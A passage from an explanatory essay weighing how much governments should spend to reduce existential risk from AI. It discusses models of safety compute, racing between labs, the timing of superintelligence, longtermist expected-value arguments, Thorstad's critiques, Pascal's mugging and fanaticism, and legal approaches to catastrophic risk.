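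Gan's paper illustrates how much depends on the missing number. He models a laboratory that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind its normal schedule. In his main scenario, the most advanced system without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months the schedule allows. If research were half as productive, the halvings would take 34 months and the laboratory could not meet both limits. The scenario shows what safety research would have to achieve, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed, because Gan fitted the productivity figure to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose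 example puts the risk at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed.

Spending can be worthwhile even when its productivity is unknown. Suppose an official thinks a $10 billion programme has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of removing a twentieth of the risk. The expected reduction is 1/200 of the risk, enough to pass the test at a 3% discount rate. The official's 10% would be a guess, but some of the early money could be spent on improving that estimate. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that information about the danger arrives while society is deciding how far to adopt AI. A government can therefore start with a small budget and raise or cut it later, which is a better reason to spend $1 billion a year than to spend 15% of GDP.

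Lashkari also asks what happens if decision-makers dislike acting on unknown probabilities. One standard approach is to choose the policy that does best under the worst probability they consider plausible. If they consider the AI experts' figures plausible, this approach favours more spending than the superforecasters' median does. But the same caution about effectiveness would mean assuming that the money does little.

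Even if an AI programme worked, the money might save more lives elsewhere. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an EA Forum post about Jones's paper, noted that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates them by cost-effectiveness, save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $10 billion would save two million people. To save as many people in expectation, an AI programme would have to remove about 1/15 of the 0.38% risk, a much harder standard than 1/200. The comparison holds only if the charities could use another $10 billion as well as they use their present funds, which the commenter doubted. It also concerns where a donor could do the most good, whereas governments routinely pay far more than $5,000 to save a citizen's life.

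### Whether it could increase the danger

Some safety research makes AI more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers concerned with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, helped develop it, and OpenAI then used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. A more reliable product attracts customers and investment, which pay for more capable systems. If that effect is large enough, spending on safety makes dangerous AI arrive sooner.

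Another commenter on the forum post observed that people trying to reduce AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and feared that $100 billion a year from a government might be "net negative", depending on who spent it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on ceilings, a regulator loses little by fixing a rule before it knows how safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capabilities. In that case the regulator can't tell in advance how much it will lose.

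Competition between companies can have a similar effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies deciding how far to push AI capability beyond what current safety methods can handle. In this model, the companies may race even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can possibly advance. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in their model, but raises or lowers the risk of doom depending on the size of the market.

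No one has measured how large these effects are in practice, so it doesn't follow that safety spending does more harm than good. But they make a general subsidy to AI companies look like a poor use of the money. Independent testing of finished systems, or research on detecting when they deceive people, is less likely to speed up development. A company might still release a system sooner because it had passed a test.

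Jones treats the pace of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on safety. Lashkari doubts that the two decisions can be separated so neatly, because most of the safety measures proposed in a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect how AI develops. He adds that total investment in AI was about 1% of US GDP, so the baseline safety budget in Jones's model would have been about sixteen times as large. It is hard to see how so much could be spent on safety, except by paying people not to build AI.

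### The cost of slowing AI down

Slowing AI also has downsides, which some people think are enormous. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He did not estimate the number of deaths or the risk from AI itself.

Jones had tried to weigh the two in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). In its model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The largest risk people should accept depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, a common assumption, the limit is 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, the limit drops to 2% or less, because people who already live well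 gain more from additional years than from additional goods. But if AI also halves death rates, the limit for these more cautious people rises to about 25%, because AI would then give them additional years by lowering their risk of dying from other causes.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped establish extinction risk as a subject, takes this reasoning further. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and superintelligent medicine could extend this to 1,400. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, average remaining life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. When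 he allows for safety improving over time, he finds that a low initial risk favours launching as soon as possible, or after a couple of months if safety is advancing exceptionally fast. Higher risks usually justify waiting a few years. For many parameter settings, he favours moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

At 0.38%, the case against a long delay is strong if Bostrom is right about the benefits. Removing the entire risk would save about 30 million people in expectation, about as many as die in six months. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a delay longer than that would lose more of the people now alive than it saved, and a delay that removed only a tenth of the risk would have to last less than 18 days. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the limits rise to about five years for removing the whole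 risk and six months for removing a tenth of it. These limits depend heavily on the size of the benefit, which is at least as speculative as the risk, and they leave out future generations, who would lose much less from a delay than from extinction.

Bostrom leaves them out too, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that judging the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the warning is not enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that most people would refuse to gamble everyone's life for a chance of living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The first objection is strongest against the high risks that Bostrom's model tolerates. The demand for consent also applies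 at 0.38%, since people may want to decide for themselves whether to accept even a small chance of death.

All of this concerns when to build AI, but a government can pay for safety research, outside audits and better computer security without delaying AI, so the 170,000 deaths a day don't count against such a programme. Gan's second paper supports this distinction with a model in which a laboratory can take extra computing power for safety from its paying customers, which doesn't delay new capabilities, or from its capabilities research, which does. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. For the same loss to customers, the best rule he tested that also slowed capabilities lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. These results assume that safety research works.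 If it does, most of the benefit at that level of loss to customers comes without delay.

Others think delay matters most. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that the heads of several rival companies supported him. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, a response to Jones's paper. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right about the remedy, a 0.38% risk supports less action than the cost-benefit test suggests, because safety research would be cheap but wouldn't reduce the risk, and a slowdown long enough to help could lead to more deaths among people now alive than it prevented.

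## Counting future generations, and the dispute over acting on small chances

Longtermists also count future generations, which could include so many people that a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would outweigh almost any other good. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people alive at any time. That allows 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, even if nobody settles space or builds conscious computers. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

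Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply this reasoning to AI in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, about a quarter of the superforecasters' 0.38%. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that risk by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. The return on that spending depends on how many future beings they expect.

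| Expected future beings | What would produce the number | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | 1 million |
| 10²⁴ | Their main estimate, which allows for wider settlement and digital minds | 1 trillion |

Bednets against malaria save about 0.025 lives per $100, so AI spending is 4,000 times as effective even on the lowest estimate. Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard evidence for the AI figures. But they calculate that bednets would be more effective only under very pessimistic assumptions, for instance if the AI risk were 0.001%, $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, and the future held 10¹⁴ beings. They think it unreasonable to accept all three assumptions.

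These returns apply to the next billion dollars, so they don't settle how large the budget should be. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure their view would still hold if the world already spent 10% of GDP on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about a more expansive one.

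Some people deny that it is a loss if future people never exist. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and a person who never exists isn't worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI might take control of civilisation without ending it, and a vast future population could then live well or badly. That reply doesn't apply to the 0.38% estimate, because the tournament counted only extinction and near-extinction.

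### What survival is worth if other dangers remain

Bostrom's figure assumes that people who avoid extinction now will go on to enjoy the full billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that they would still face all the dangers of later centuries. In his simplest model, each century of human life has value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction from all causes together. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

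*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose a programme lowers the risk in this century only. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, so an absolute cut of *a* in the risk adds *a* × *v*/*r*. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* is an absolute cut of *f* × *r*, so the *r* cancels and the programme adds *f* × *v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only *v*, the value of one century.

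If AI risk is as high as the superforecasters estimate, removing a tenth of it lowers total risk by 0.038 percentage points. If total risk is 1% a century, the superforecasters' median for all causes by 2100, that cut adds 0.038 of a century's value. If total risk is one in six, as Toby Ord estimates, it adds about 0.002. Each percentage point removed is worth more when total risk is low, because the people saved can expect a longer future. The difference widens if later centuries are better or more populous than this one. The table uses Thorstad's formulas to value the same cut, in units of the present century's value.

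| Value of later centuries | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of one in six |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 3.8 | 0.014 |
| Grows with the square of time | About 760 | 0.15 |

Even the smallest of these values represents many lives. At ten billion lives a century, 0.038 of a century is 380 million lives and 0.002 is over 20 million. Counting only present lives, a $10 billion AI programme had to remove about 1/15 of the 0.38% risk to match charities that save a life for $5,000. With constant value per century, it has to remove about 1/110 if the total risk is one in six, and 1/1,900 if it is 1%. Thorstad's model removes the astronomical numbers but still gives a stronger case for spending than counting only people alive today. He accepts that reducing extinction risk may be quite valuable at present levels of spending.

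Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay constant. Many believe humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the danger will fall sharply. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, rather than the tenth of a century it would be worth if the risk stayed constant. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the value drops to 0.4 centuries.

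Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Wiser institutions might reduce it somewhat, but probably not a hundredfold. Colonies on Mars would protect humanity from asteroids, but might not stop a hostile superintelligence. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the danger comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about extinction mostly blame new technology. Thorstad leaves open the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single body that can manage every other threat. If that is likely, surviving the arrival of AI is worth far more than Thorstad's simple model implies. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, extends Thorstad's model to cover risk that changes over time in more complicated ways and reductions in risk that last for different lengths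 of time.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that longtermists make errors in their calculations, including confusing the risk over all future time with the risk in a single century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. People alive today can lower the risk in their own century, but they can do little about the risk in later ones.

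Another mistake is to ignore background risk. In a 2017 paper, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in every century. Using one model, they estimated that it would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

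The remaining mistake is to assume that the population will grow to fill the space available. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and according to one projection that Thorstad cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Counting future generations would then raise the number of lives at stake less than fivefold, from 8 billion to at most 38 billion.

Nobody can forecast birth rates centuries ahead with any confidence, and the projection leaves out digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill would also point out that the expected number of future people depends heavily on unlikely futures with huge populations. Suppose someone expects ten billion people a century for a million years, but sees a 1% chance of a trillion a century for 100 million years. That 1% chance makes the expected number about a hundred times larger. The very large totals therefore come mostly from futures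 that probably won't happen, and some people think such small probabilities shouldn't decide what we do.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The best-known argument against acting on small chances is a thought experiment. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. The stranger's story is almost certainly false. But adding a few symbols makes the number of victims vastly larger without making the story much more complicated, so the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Someone who always maximised expected value would have to pay. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain why refusing is rational.

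In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal can expect 100 happy days in return for one, so he hands over the wallet.

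Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, beats any sure modest good. There are problems with rejecting this view, even though it sounds absurd. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a sure benefit, such as saving a thousand lives, and then offers a series of gambles. If each step lowers the chance of success by, say, 1% and multiplies the lives saved by a thousand, each gamble looks better than the one before. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is one in a trillion. Anyone who accepts every step must prefer that last gamble to saving the thousand lives for sure, unless they give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who rejects a step must hold that, at some point, no increase in the number of lives saved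 could make up for a 1% lower chance.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) raises another problem with rejecting fanaticism. What people should do can then depend on things their choice can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively side with expected value, though they think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

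Whether any of this applies to AI depends on which probability is small. The estimated 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction is about one in 260. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, that is roughly an American's risk of dying in a car accident over four decades, and people wear seat belts and buy insurance because of that risk. The 0.38% is therefore not a tiny probability, though Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that it is unreliable.

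The chance that a particular grant prevents extinction is far smaller. If a $10 billion programme removed 1/200 of the 0.38% risk, it would have about a one-in-53,000 chance of preventing extinction. A $100,000 grant, as a proportional share of the programme, would have a chance of about one in five billion.

Longtermists reply that people act on tiny chances in ordinary life. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. Greaves and MacAskill also mention voting, which many people think they ought to do even though one vote brings hardly any expected benefit to any particular person. But all the votes together are certain to decide the election, and a seat-belt law is almost certain to save many lives across a country. By contrast, all the grants in an AI programme together would probably make no difference to whether humanity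 survives. The comparison with voting supports contributing a small share to a project only if the project itself is worthwhile.

The programme therefore has to be judged as a whole, and one in 53,000 is about twenty times the cyclist's risk. Governments have acted on smaller chances. NASA's Spaceguard Survey of asteroids had cost $71 million by 2012, and on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions it lowered the risk of extinction by only about one in three billion, though it also tracked smaller asteroids that are more likely to hit. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the worry about fanaticism is weaker for a society than for a single donor.

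Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, but the result then depends on how a government divides up the decision. With a threshold of one in a million, it could approve the $10 billion programme yet have to reject each of the 100,000 grants that make it up. The cost-benefit case that leaves out future generations doesn't rely on an astronomical payoff, so it would hold even if Greaves and MacAskill's argument were fanatical.

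In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020), Christian Tarsney examines when the case for longtermism depends on minute probabilities. He models how our influence on the future fades over time, once with humanity spreading through space and once with it staying on Earth. Longtermism does well if people simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world its advantage comes mainly from minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. The case for it therefore depends either on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious, or on a tolerance for fanaticism, which means letting such tiny probabilities decide what we do.

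Thorstad uses the space model to compare two projects that each cost $1 million. One is certain to add 10,000 years of healthy life, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity then settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the second project is worth more as long as the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. With slower settlement, the limit drops to about 0.15%. Making the yearly risk ten times smaller raises the value of survival roughly ten-thousandfold, because the settled volume grows with the cube of time. Someone who thinks the risk is too high for the second project may therefore still favour it because of a small chance that they are wrong.

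### Giving the worst case extra weight

Ignoring tiny probabilities gives remote disasters less weight than their expected value, but legal scholars have also considered rules that give them more. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments neglect catastrophic risks, though he mostly kept to cost-benefit analysis. Where nobody could state a probability, he suggested dividing a government's spending on a danger by the cost of the disaster. The result is the probability that would justify the budget if the money removed the whole risk. If each of 330 million American lives is valued at $7 million, spending $1 billion a year implies an extinction risk of about 0.003% over 75 years, less than a hundredth of the superforecasters' figure. An official who is sure that the risk is higher has a reason to consider spending more, even without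 a precise estimate.

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, regardless of probability. Applied literally, it gives a poor argument for AI safety research, because humanity might go extinct with or without the research, and extinction after spending the money is worse than extinction without spending it. Bostrom rejects maximin for a similar reason. He says it implies that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow, since nobody can eliminate every risk of extinction.

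Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House's regulatory office, defends a narrower use of the rule in *Maximin* (2020). He thinks it is usually a mistake, because removing a worst case can cost a lot and achieve little. But it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities, one option has a much worse worst case than the others, and avoiding that option doesn't cost too much. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one can estimate the risk from AI, Sunstein's first condition is met. The cost condition is harder to satisfy, because a permanent ban on superintelligent AI might remove the worst case but at an enormous cost, and a cheap research budget would leave it possible.

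Recent legal work on AI makes more modest proposals. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) criticises regulators for concentrating on immediate harms and sets out principles for preparing for rare, very large ones. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses the problem that nobody could sue a company after a large enough catastrophe. It proposes letting courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Companies would then have a reason to pay for safety before a catastrophe, and the damages would still reflect how likely the catastrophe was.

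Strong versions of the precautionary principle hold that people should not take a potentially dangerous step until someone shows that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects that such a rule forbids everything, including precautions, which carry risks too. Thorstad notes, for example, that Ord and others oppose research into deflecting asteroids because the same technology could steer one towards Earth. Similarly, AI safety research may speed up AI development, and a long pause could delay treatments that would save lives. Officials who invoke precaution, whether for or against slowing AI, therefore still have to estimate both the risk of extinction and how many people would die because of a delay.
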